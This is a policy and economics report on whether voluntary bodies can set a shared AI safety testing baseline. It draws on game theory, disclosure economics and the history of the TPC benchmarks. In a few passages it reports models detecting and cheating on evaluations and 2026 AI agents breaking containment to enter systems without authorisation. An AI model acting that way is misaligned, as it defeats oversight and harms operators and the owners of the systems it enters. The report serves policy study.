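# Can a Voluntary Consortium Build a Globally Accepted Baseline for AI Safety Testing? Theory, Precedents and the Record So Far

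## What a safety-testing baseline is and who would have to accept it

AI safety testing means giving an AI system prepared tasks to find out whether it does something harmful or helps its users do so. Developers test their own products, and government institutes, universities and hired specialists also test them, often with their own tests. A baseline would be a common minimum set of tests, with pass levels where they exist, that developers, buyers and governments expect every system of a given kind to undergo.

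Several industry-led and mixed bodies are trying to write such a baseline without any legal power to enforce it. One is MLCommons, a non-profit association that already ran benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and now publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. In *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons*, written when Google backed the safety project, Sinha and Croak (2023) compared its goal to the five-star safety rating that car makers advertise and said that AI safety had no comparable benchmark yet.

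### Four things that go by the name of a standard

The word "standard" conflates a test method, a pass level, an attestation and a consequence. Different organisations can supply each, and a test can have some without the others. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and somebody wants to know whether it gives dangerous advice, such as which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed.

The test method is the recipe for finding out. Here it might consist of 1,000 prompts asking for dangerous advice, a rule for deciding which replies count as violations, and instructions for running the test. If the prompts and the scoring rule stay fixed, so that people can compare one system with another, the method is a benchmark. The system under test is the chatbot with whatever filters and safeguards it runs with, which matters because the bare model underneath may answer questions that the finished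 product blocks. The test harness is the software and settings through which the tester runs the system. Settings sound like a detail, but the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with software tools.)

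Testers often use an evaluator model, an AI model that judges whether a reply breaks the rules, so that people don't have to read a thousand replies for every product. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford collection of five safety benchmarks from November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues used model judges for four of the five. Some testers also keep a hidden test set, which they hold back so that developers cannot train on it. Sinha and Croak warned that openly available prompts may already be in training data, often by accident. The US measurement agency NIST launched a testbed in July 2026 that uses sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

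A tester can follow the recipe exactly and still learn little. The 1,000 prompts have weak construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, because a chatbot that refuses every request, including harmless ones about cleaning a kitchen, would get a perfect score. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, detects this behaviour by mixing safe prompts with unsafe ones. A test can also reach saturation, when most systems score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A model may also have evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, and may behave better in a test than it would with a customer. The problems extend beyond chatbots. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The *Issue Brief* on early best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an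 association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that the measurement science of AI safety is relatively immature.

The pass level is a separate decision. Ten violations in 1,000 prompts may be tolerable in a research tool for chemists and alarming in a homework helper for children, and no measurement can determine where to set the limit. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which governs how US federal agencies use standards, makes a related distinction. It counts test methods as standards, and it advises agencies that mainly empirical standards for measurement or testing will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. So a government could adopt a consortium's 1,000 prompts with fairly little argument and still want to set its own limit. A benchmark can also rank products without setting a limit.

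Attestation here means a statement that the test took place as described, on the product actually on sale. It matters a great deal who makes that statement. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for testing, auditing or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, separates first-party assessment (by the provider), second-party assessment (by someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser) and third-party assessment (by someone independent of the provider and with no user's interest). An outside consultant working on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. Certification is a third party's statement about the product, while accreditation is a third party's statement that the assessors themselves are competent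 and impartial.

ISO/IEC use "attestation" slightly differently, to mean a statement that a product meets its stated requirements, so someone must first have set those requirements. Their term "verification", which covers confirming that claims about results already obtained are true, is closer to the narrower sense. In either case, the person attesting has to know a good deal about the system and how it was tested. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of advanced systems increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tool access and harness, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The statement can also go out of date. If the company updates its chatbot, someone has to repeat the assessment, or the statement will describe a version that is no longer sold.

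Failing a test often has no consequence. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so any penalty has to come from elsewhere. It may come from a court, an agency or a gatekeeper, which is a party whose refusal shuts a firm out of a market, such as an insurer, a web browser maker, a card network or a large buyer. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission could punish AI companies that break public safety promises. The consequence can also change while the test stays the same. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Once its protocol had been shown to work, models would have to pass before deployment in the US market, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from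 breaking the world* reported.

### Who writes and runs the tests

A voluntary consortium is a body that organisations join by choice and that has no legal power to impose its rules. Its founders can design it more or less as they like. A standards development organisation, such as ISO or IEC, works under formal rules. The Office of Management and Budget names five attributes for such bodies: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, which it defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. According to ANSI (2021), the American National Standards Institute, which oversees standards developers in the United States, the historical criterion for balance in safety standards is that no single interest category holds more than one third of the seats on the body that decides. A consortium in which AI developers held most of the votes would fail that criterion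 regardless of the quality of its test prompts.

The boundary between these two types can end up in court. AMTSO, an association for anti-malware testing standards, claimed to be a standards development organisation to escape the strictest form of US antitrust liability. In June 2019, the Department of Justice intervened to argue that whether AMTSO qualified was an open question of fact (Competition Policy International, 2019).

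A self-regulatory organisation goes further than writing tests by setting rules for its members and disciplining them, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded body that polices securities firms under government oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA but without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

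Governments have their own testing institutes, and ten of these (nine national ones and the European Union's) belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not listed as a member. At least one of these institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute, has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements, though it hopes that its best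 practice could later inform formal standards.

Companies belong to several of these bodies. OpenAI takes part in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI and in a consortium led by NIST, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation, a newer body that will write assessment criteria for AI. A long membership list is therefore weak evidence that anybody uses a given test.

### Common use and legal force

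A de facto standard is a specification that most of a market follows even though no law requires it. If every large chatbot maker published its score on the 1,000 prompts because customers compared the scores, the prompts would be a de facto standard. Under World Trade Organization rules, which ANSI (2022) reproduces in a handbook, compliance with a "standard" is not mandatory, and a document with mandatory compliance is a "technical regulation".

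A voluntary test can later acquire legal force without any action by the people who wrote it. A legislature may write the test into a statute, or an agency may make it a condition of purchase. A law may also attach a presumption of conformity to the test, which means that meeting it counts as meeting the law until someone shows otherwise. Wide use can help a test gain legal force. The Office of Management and Budget directs US agencies to prefer consensus standards, but they may use other private standards where no suitable consensus standard exists. It asks them to consider, among other things, how widely a standard is used in the marketplace.

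### Checks for global acceptance

"Globally accepted" is vague enough that a consortium could claim it with little evidence. The table breaks it into four checks that a reader can apply to any test. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. For example, three jurisdictions is one reasonable reading of "several".

| Check | What would meet it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report results | Most frontier developers, Chinese ones included, publish results on the same test for their current leading models | Membership of the consortium, or a result for a model that the developer has since replaced |
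| Auditors attest to the results | Independent third parties state that the test was properly run on a named system | The developer's own declaration, or one from a consultant under its control |
| Regulators cite or accept the test | Authorities in at least three jurisdictions name it in rules or guidance, or accept its results as evidence | Praise in a speech, or officials attending meetings |
| Buyers ask for it | Large customers in more than one region write it into tenders or contracts | A seller quoting its score in advertising |

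A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and it is hard to define that group without including Chinese companies. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap for open models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A voluntary consortium could only try to persuade Chinese developers to take part. Even the Hassabis plan, which aims at eventual compulsion, does not explain how a body anchored in the United States would get them to submit their models, as TechCentral noted.

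HELM Safety shows how the check on developers works in practice, though its figures are now out of date. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for published results on five safety benchmarks for 24 prominent models, counting results from either the developer or the benchmark's creators. Thirteen models, including all three Chinese ones, had no result on any of the five, and no benchmark had a full, current result for more than five models. The Stanford group then ran all five benchmarks on all 24 models itself, but that did not make the benchmarks accepted in the sense used here, because outsiders can test a model even if its developer ignores the benchmark.

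Acceptance by regulators can be checked just as concretely, by counting the jurisdictions whose rules name a consortium's test. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, including independent evaluation of models, with a regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that there is no draft legislation yet. Australia would count if the eventual rules name the test, but not if they require "independent evaluation" and leave the choice of test open, although auditors might settle on the consortium's test anyway.

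A baseline may pass some of these checks and fail others. If American developers and their corporate customers treated a test as routine, but Chinese developers ignored it and no regulator mentioned it, the test would be a de facto standard in part of the market. Acceptance can also be limited to one layer. Ten regulators might use the same 1,000 prompts but set different limits on violations, so they would share a method but not a pass level. A shared method would still save developers a lot of duplicated testing.

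### Why the question matters now

Developers currently test by their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, which share some elements but make separate commitments. In 2026, AI agents reached real systems without authorisation. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures, and in June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts. US agencies have since defined a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the accompanying practices, which are voluntary. Under another voluntary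 commitment, made with the White House, leading AI companies will have outside auditors examine their controls, but each company picks its own auditor, and without a common test the auditor has little to measure against besides the company's own framework. A test for dangerous advice would probably have missed the agents' break-ins, so a baseline for chatbots cannot simply double as a baseline for agents.

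### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether a voluntary body can succeed. Economic theory can show when firms gain from following a common standard voluntarily and when each would rather let others bear the cost, but it can't settle which of these situations AI developers are in. Case histories from computing and other industries show what voluntary bodies have achieved and under what conditions, though there are few of them and people remember the successes better than the failures. Statistical studies and a field experiment can help separate the effect of a voluntary programme, or of an auditor's incentives, from the characteristics of the firms involved, but those firms come from other industries. Technical studies of the tests can show whether a score means what it appears to mean, but not whether anyone will adopt the test. Adoption records show who uses a test today,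 but not who will keep using it once failing it has serious consequences. Law determines which private tests a regulator may rely on and what competitors may agree among themselves, but it can allow a baseline without giving anyone a reason to use it.

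## What economic theory predicts about voluntary standards

A company follows a voluntary standard because it expects to gain from it, and the gain usually depends on what its competitors do. Economists model such situations as games, which specify the players, their choices, and each player's payoff from every combination of choices. Two small games capture much of the disagreement over whether AI companies would follow a common safety test. The payoffs are invented, but only their order matters for the basic argument.

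### Two games

In the compatibility game, two developers each choose between test formats X and Y. If they choose the same format, customers can compare the products, auditors have only one procedure to learn, and each firm earns 3. If they choose different formats, each earns 0. Once both use X, a firm that switched alone to Y would earn 0, so neither switches and nobody has to enforce the arrangement. Both using Y would be just as stable. Simcoe (2010) points out in *Standard Setting Committees* that network effects (the gain to each user from others using the same thing) make compatibility standards self-enforcing but hard to establish, because firms and users often wait to see whether a new technology will succeed.

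In the costly-safety game, each developer either tests thoroughly and holds back a product that fails, or skips testing and launches. If both test, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 1. If only one tests, it earns 0 while its rival takes the market and earns 4. A developer therefore earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing if its rival tests, and 1 by skipping and 0 by testing if its rival skips. Skipping earns more in both cases, so both developers skip and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested.

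A joint promise to test does not change these payoffs, but a penalty for skipping does, and if it exceeds 1, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Repetition can also help. Suppose the firms face the same choice at every release, and each stops testing for good once the other has skipped. A firm that skips then gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so it keeps testing as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This only works if each firm can see whether the other tested, and a company that thinks its next model might decide the race won't care much about later rounds.

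Safety testing involves both games. Agreeing on the prompts, the scoring rule and the test harness resembles the compatibility game, since most firms are better off with one method than with five. Delaying a profitable model after a bad result resembles the costly-safety game. MLPerf, MLCommons's benchmark suite for the speed of AI hardware, is close to the compatibility game because a chip maker is free to sell a chip that gets a slow result. A safety consortium could get every company to adopt its method without affecting which models they release.

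Some developers may oppose even a shared testing method. Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that firms often profit more when their products are incompatible with their rivals', especially dominant firms with an installed base of customers. Their argument is about product compatibility, but it seems to apply to safety testing too. A leading developer whose customers already trust its own safety reports may be worse off if a shared method makes those reports easy to compare with competitors'.

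The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, thinks a bare agreement among the companies to restrain innovation is unlikely to work. His worry is partly the reverse of the one in the costly-safety game. Competitors who are allowed to set output together will choose the most profitable level, which is almost certainly well below the level that is best for the public. He prefers a properly constructed standards body, whose members can agree not to deploy a product they have found unsafe.

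### The joining condition

Most real cases fall somewhere between the two games, and a simple inequality helps to place them. A firm complies with a standard when

buyer premium + expected sanction ≥ test cost + cost of delay.

The buyer premium is the extra money the firm earns because customers prefer a compliant product. The expected sanction is what the firm would lose by not complying, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The test cost covers staff, computing power and fees. The cost of delay is the revenue the firm would lose if a bad result held back the release, multiplied by the chance of that happening.

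A hypothetical developer has a new chatbot that would cost $2 million to test. There is a one-in-four chance of a bad result, which would mean eight weeks of repairs at $10 million of lost revenue a week, so the expected cost of delay is $20 million. Complying would bring in an extra $6 million from cautious customers and avoid an expected $2 million of damage from bad publicity. The developer may also face a gatekeeper, such as an insurer. If it doesn't comply, there is a 30 per cent chance that the insurer checks and refuses cover, which would lose the developer $100 million of business sales.

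| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | No gatekeeper | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper, with delay twice as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer premium | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected sanction: publicity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected sanction: gatekeeper | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Test cost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of delay | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain from complying | −14 | +16 | −4 |

Even a 14 per cent chance of refusal by the gatekeeper would close the gap in the first column. But if competition doubles the value of each week, as in the last column, the same chance of refusal is too low. A voluntary standard could therefore hold for years in a calm market and fail when competition intensifies, which is when people would most want it to hold.

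Insurers act as gatekeepers of this kind in other industries. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, Dranove and Jin (2010) mention that many American health insurers refuse to pay for services at hospitals without a credential from the industry's own accreditation body. Hovenkamp notes that insurance companies often belong to standards bodies and sometimes refuse to insure products that do not meet the approved standard.

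The inequality covers only the decision to join. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski separate a firm's choice to join a voluntary programme, which depends on the benefits and costs as the firm sees them, from its later choice to follow the rules or shirk, which is likely to depend on monitoring. In the example, a developer that runs the test, gets a bad result and launches anyway pays only the $2 million. It still collects the $6 million premium if customers check only for the consortium's logo.

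### Silence as bad news

The buyer premium depends on what customers infer from a missing result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that nearly all sellers would disclose their results voluntarily, because buyers would assume that an undisclosed result was bad. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five developers know that their chatbots would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and that buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no developer publishes its score, buyers expect the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing, so they do. Buyers now know that the unpublished scores average 30, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. The remaining two scores average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Buyers can then work out that the one unpublished score is the lowest, so they learn the quality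 of all five chatbots without a law requiring disclosure.

The argument needs several assumptions, and AI developers may violate most of them:

- **Publishing has to be cheap.** If it costs the equivalent of 25 points, the developer with 50 would gain only 20 by leaving the silent group, so it stays there with the two worst.
- **Buyers have to believe that the seller knows its own result.** A developer that never ran the test has nothing to hide, and buyers can't tell it from one that ran the test and buried the score. This even gives a developer who fears a bad result a reason not to test.
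- **Buyers have to be suspicious enough.** In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't, and many of those on the receiving end were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot customers rarely get such feedback, since few of them ever learn how a silent developer's product would have scored.
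- **Buyers have to want roughly the same thing.** Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and customers weigh them differently, a firm may keep quiet even if disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad.

The published result also has to be true, or at least checkable. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A wary customer would want to know who checked the chart and which comparisons the salesman left out.

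Dranove and Jin conclude that unravelling often does not occur in practice, which creates a need for third parties to publish results. The gaps that the HELM Safety group found in AI developers' published results fit that conclusion. Dranove and Jin also cite an argument that the obvious alternative, a legal duty to disclose, is difficult to enact because the benefits are spread thinly over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers who have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

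A consortium can increase participation by publishing less. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, show that under plausible conditions a certifier informs the public best by announcing only whether a firm passed. In the example where certification costs 25 points, only the developers with scores of 90 and 70 join if exact scores are published. If the certifier instead sets a pass mark of 50 and publishes only who passed, buyers expect a score of 70 from developers that pass (the average of 90, 70 and 50) and 20 from those that fail or stay silent. The developer with 50 then gains 50 points for a cost of 25, so it joins. Customers can no longer tell the best developers from the merely adequate ones, which may be acceptable if the aim is to set a minimum rather than a ranking.

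### Clubs and their badges

Another way to raise the premium is to restrict who may claim it. In an article on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, Potoski and Prakash treat a voluntary programme as a club. Members accept costs that the law doesn't impose. In return they share a good reputation, which the club can deny to outsiders (it is excludable) and each member can use without diminishing it for the others (it is non-rivalrous). A successful club gets firms to do more than they would have done alone.

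An AI safety testing consortium that publishes its prompts and scoring rule helps everyone coordinate, but it also lets non-members use the method. It can then reserve only other benefits for members, such as a protected mark, an official grade, or access to a hidden test set.

Clubs also face a tension between attracting members and upholding standards, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *Government Clubs*. If a consortium asks for little, companies will join without changing anything, but if it asks for a lot, the companies with the worst products have the most reason to stay out. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes worldwide, found large differences in how effective their rules were: weak monitoring lets members shirk even where standards are strong, and weak standards let a programme claim misleadingly that it achieves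 as much as others. Outsiders find these differences hard to detect. Researchers have looked for this kind of shirking in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, a well-known case.

A further problem for a global baseline is that a badge doesn't distinguish a company if every other company has one too. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models the conflict between crowding, which gives members a reason to keep the club small, and free-riding, in which firms enjoy the public benefit while others pay for it. In the joining condition, the buyer premium shrinks as adoption spreads, but the sanction may grow because the last company without a badge is conspicuous. A consortium might therefore attract its first members with the prospect of extra sales, while the last ones join to avoid embarrassment or the loss of an insurer.

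### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Companies can also choose which certifier to approach. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse this choice as a three-step game. The owner of a product or technology picks a certifier. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but users trust its approval more.

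In an example with invented numbers, a strict evaluator approves 40 per cent of chatbots and 90 per cent of potential customers buy after its approval, while a lenient one approves 90 per cent and half the customers buy. The developer can expect to win 36 per cent of customers with the strict evaluator and 45 per cent with the lenient one, so it chooses the lenient one. For an unknown start-up, a lenient evaluator's approval may persuade only 20 per cent of customers, or 18 per cent overall, which makes the strict evaluator the better choice. Lerner and Tirole show more generally that sponsors of more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

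*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, compares economic theory with the policies of actual standards bodies. Bodies that were friendlier to technology sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to have better standards. A company's choice of a sponsor-friendly certifier is therefore weak evidence that its product is bad. A companion theory paper, *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005), shows that a standards body works as a certifier only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

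Users' interests may not be enough to ensure safety. In these models, the certifier has to stay credible because sceptical users refuse to adopt what it certifies. But if a chatbot helps a customer defraud strangers, the strangers bear the harm, and the customer may have liked the product because it was permissive. Customers' scepticism gives a certifier no reason to protect people who aren't customers. This matters for the White House commitment, under which each AI company picks its own outside auditor.

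Sellers can also hide failed attempts at certification. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, find that under some conditions sellers first apply to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then turn to a less demanding one if they are rejected. A developer could do the same with private evaluators and publish only the favorable report. A consortium could prevent this by requiring members to register a test before running it, if it also controls who may run the test.

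### Why consensus takes so long

No one can shop for certificates until there is an agreed test. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compare a committee, whose members negotiate before committing, with a market, in which one firm commits and others may follow. The committee is slower but more likely to achieve coordination, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which members keep negotiating but any of them may commit first, does better still. An AI developer would be making such a commitment if it started publishing results on a draft consortium test before the final vote.

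Committees are slow largely because their members want different winners. In the compatibility game both formats paid the same, but suppose that the firm whose format wins earns 4 and the other earns 2. Both still prefer agreement to none, and each now has a reason to wait for the other to give in. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition between two proposals whose quality only their sponsors know. Sponsors of better proposals hold out longer, so the better proposal wins, after a delay. The time for which a proposal of quality q holds out is

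t(q) = (v / r) × ln(μ / K(q)).

Here r is the rate at which the firms discount the future, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by proposals of quality q or higher. The vested interest v is the winner's advantage as a fraction of the loser's payoff, so v is 1 when the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 2. If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, a sponsor with a proposal of quality 0.8 holds out for about one year when v is 0.1 and about ten years when v is 1. These figures illustrate how strongly delay depends on what the winner stands to gain and should not be read as forecasts.

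Farrell and Simcoe find that immediately choosing a proposal at random can be better than waiting, and that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both. That party might be a government that sets a deadline, a neutral member with the deciding vote, or a large customer that bypasses the committee. They also note that the cost of membership, staff and travel encourages over-representation of the firms with the strongest vested interests.

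Simcoe found evidence that commercial stakes slow the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that writes many of the standards behind the internet. Between 1993 and 2001, the private sector's share of participants rose from roughly half to over 80 per cent. Simcoe followed 2,601 proposals submitted from 1993 to 2003 and measured how commercial each committee was by the email addresses on its mailing list. Slow committees might have had harder technical problems, so he used a comparison group of documents that went through the same review but carried no official endorsement, which gave companies little reason to fight over them. He estimated that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed to produce a standard, or about eight months for the 30-point rise over the decade. The average standard took 774 days.

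The comparison is imperfect because a proposal that met strong resistance could move to the unendorsed track. Simcoe tried to correct for this by using the wording of first drafts to infer which track their writers had intended. He also notes that some delay is useful because the technology improves in the meantime. In his model, the search for agreement takes too long only when firms want different proposals to win and find it costly to compensate each other.

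AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a committee that needs two years to agree on a test may settle on one for products that are no longer sold. Agreement may also be easier at the IETF than on AI safety testing. Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides prefer either proposal to having no standard, but when a committee negotiates a pass level for safety, some members may prefer no standard, and they lose nothing by waiting.

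### Who wins when one body sets the rules

Some private bodies have become the world's accepted rule-makers. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied three of them: ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts. They surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews, and they summarise the results in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). They argue that influence goes to those who learn early what is on the international agenda and speak with a single voice, and doesn't follow from a country's economic power. Both abilities depend on how well domestic organisations pass on information and combine interests. American institutions do this well in finance and poorly in product standards, while European institutions do the reverse, so American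 interests tend to prevail in accounting rules and European interests in rules for manufactured goods.

If AI safety tests follow the pattern of product standards, American developers could lead the market and still fail to get the test they want. That pattern may well not hold for AI, because Büthe and Mattli studied bodies that had already become the uncontested focal point in their field. AI has several rival bodies, and companies that dislike the direction of one can put their effort into another. Büthe and Mattli also found that states played little part in setting standards, which seems unlikely for AI because governments treat it as a matter of national security.

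### Conditions that evidence can test

The theory yields several predictions that evidence from other industries, or from AI itself, could contradict:

- Companies should agree on prompts and formats sooner than on pass levels, and they should publish results on a shared test well before any of them delays a product because of one.
- Compliance should jump where an insurer, a large customer or another gatekeeper turns away products without a result, and it should weaken when each week of delay becomes more expensive.
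- Voluntary publication should be patchy unless outsiders can tell who has run the test and buyers see comparable results again and again.
- Members of a programme without monitoring should behave about as badly as non-members, or worse.
- Where companies choose their own assessors and can hide failures, well-known companies should drift towards lenient ones.
- Committees should take longer as the commercial stakes rise, and less time when a neutral party can break a deadlock.

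Theory can't determine the payoffs, which depend on whether customers will pay $6 million extra for a tested chatbot or nothing extra at all. A consortium that guesses wrong will be in the costly-safety game when it expected the compatibility game. The models also don't require the test to be valid. If customers couldn't tell a valid set of prompts from a worthless one, companies would coordinate on either just as readily.

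## Case histories of computer performance benchmarks

In the 1980s, every computer manufacturer published impressive test results, but buyers and other outsiders could not compare them. AI customers have a similar problem now. Three voluntary bodies have since built tests that competing companies share: the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) for databases, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) for processors, and MLCommons for AI hardware. None had legal authority over the companies whose products it measured.

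### The TPC and the databases that knew the questions

In the early 1980s, banks and shops began to let clerks and customers update a central database directly, for example by withdrawing cash from a machine. Manufacturers competed over whose system could handle the most transactions per second, and many quoted results on TP1, a test that came out of IBM. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), a history by the TPC's administrator, says that TP1 inflated scores by leaving out the network and the time users take to think, and that nobody supervised how companies ran it. Journalists and customers distrusted the results, and each manufacturer thought its competitors' exaggerations were ruining everyone's credibility.

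In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray published a better test, called DebitCredit, in a trade magazine under the name "Anon et al". According to the TPC, he had written most of the paper himself. DebitCredit included the network and the users. It required 95 per cent of transactions to finish within a second, and it required companies to publish the cost of the whole system, including five years of maintenance. Commentators praised it, but companies then dropped the requirements that hurt their scores, so for three years the industry still had no comparable results.

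In August 1988 the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the TPC. It released its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. TPC-A was largely DebitCredit with some changes, such as a looser time limit. The TPC also required a Full Disclosure Report, which made all the test data public, so competitors could see which equipment had produced a score and what that equipment cost.

Competitors read the reports and complained, but the TPC had no procedure for handling complaints. Over the next two years it gave its Technical Advisory Board the job of investigating them. The board makes a recommendation, all the members vote, and the TPC removes a result from its official list if they find a serious violation. In June 1991 it added rules on advertising because companies were making claims that went well beyond their results. It has sometimes fined companies for major violations.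 Shanley thinks these rules stopped blatant misuse of the TPC's name but admits that many journalists and users thought they did not go far enough.

By 1994, 33 companies were publishing TPC results. The best TPC-A score had risen from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a factor of about 111, while the cost per unit of performance had fallen to a fifth. Shanley says real systems did not improve nearly that much. The early entries were badly tuned, and companies learned from one another how to run the test. They also fixed faults that the test had exposed, so some of the work done to raise scores benefited customers.

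The worst dispute came in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software solely to raise its TPC-A results. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, which was at least partly true, since the rules contained nothing about features built for the test. The TPC never formally decided whether Oracle's option was such a feature, but it banned these "benchmark specials" from then on. The new rule prohibited technology whose main purpose was to improve scores and that had no corresponding real-world use. Oracle did not test its option against the rule and had withdrawn all its results by October 1994.

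From the end of 1993, the TPC also required a certified auditor to approve every result before a company could submit or publicise it. Previously, the TPC could remove a bad result only after the company had advertised it, when competitors had already been harmed.

Rivals still had a role in policing results after the TPC began requiring auditors to approve them. In 2000, somebody challenged a result that Compaq and Microsoft had obtained on TPC-C, the successor to TPC-A. The tested database was split across several machines and could not update its primary key, the field that uniquely identifies each record. The TPC ruled against the result and declined to name the challenger, as Computerworld New Zealand's *Benchmarking Group Withdraws Microsoft SQL Rating* reported. Microsoft's product manager called the rule ambiguous and claimed that earlier results from Oracle and others had the same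 flaw. Within about a month, companies had withdrawn ten more results, which dated back to 1996 and used Oracle or Sybase databases, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (2000). Some trade papers suspected Oracle of starting the dispute. All of these results had required an auditor's approval, so the auditors had either missed the problem or read the rule differently.

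According to IT Jungle (2004), some of the most egregious gaming of TPC-C was in the prices companies quoted for their equipment, rather than in the speed.

A legitimate improvement did more harm to a TPC benchmark than any of these tricks. TPC-D, which had its first result in December 1995, measured how quickly a database could answer complex business questions. Suppose a retailer has a hundred million sales records and a manager asks for last year's sales by country. The database normally has to read through the records. If an administrator knows the question is coming, the database can keep a running total for each country and answer almost immediately. Database companies call such a stored answer a materialized view.

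TPC-D had 17 fixed questions, which everyone could read in advance. In November 1998 Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, offered $1 million to anyone who could get Microsoft's database to answer question 5 at even one per cent of Oracle's speed. The winner would have to finish in under two hours on a terabyte of data (Enterprise Systems Journal, *A Benchmark Battle Broadens*, 1999). By February the same question took 0.75 seconds on a 64-processor machine (Enterprise Systems Journal, *Microsoft Meets Oracle Challenge (Sort of)*, 1999). Microsoft was among the companies that complained about materialized views, which its product did not yet support (Redmond Channel Partner, *Shiloh, W2K Advanced Server Get Serious Test*, 1999).

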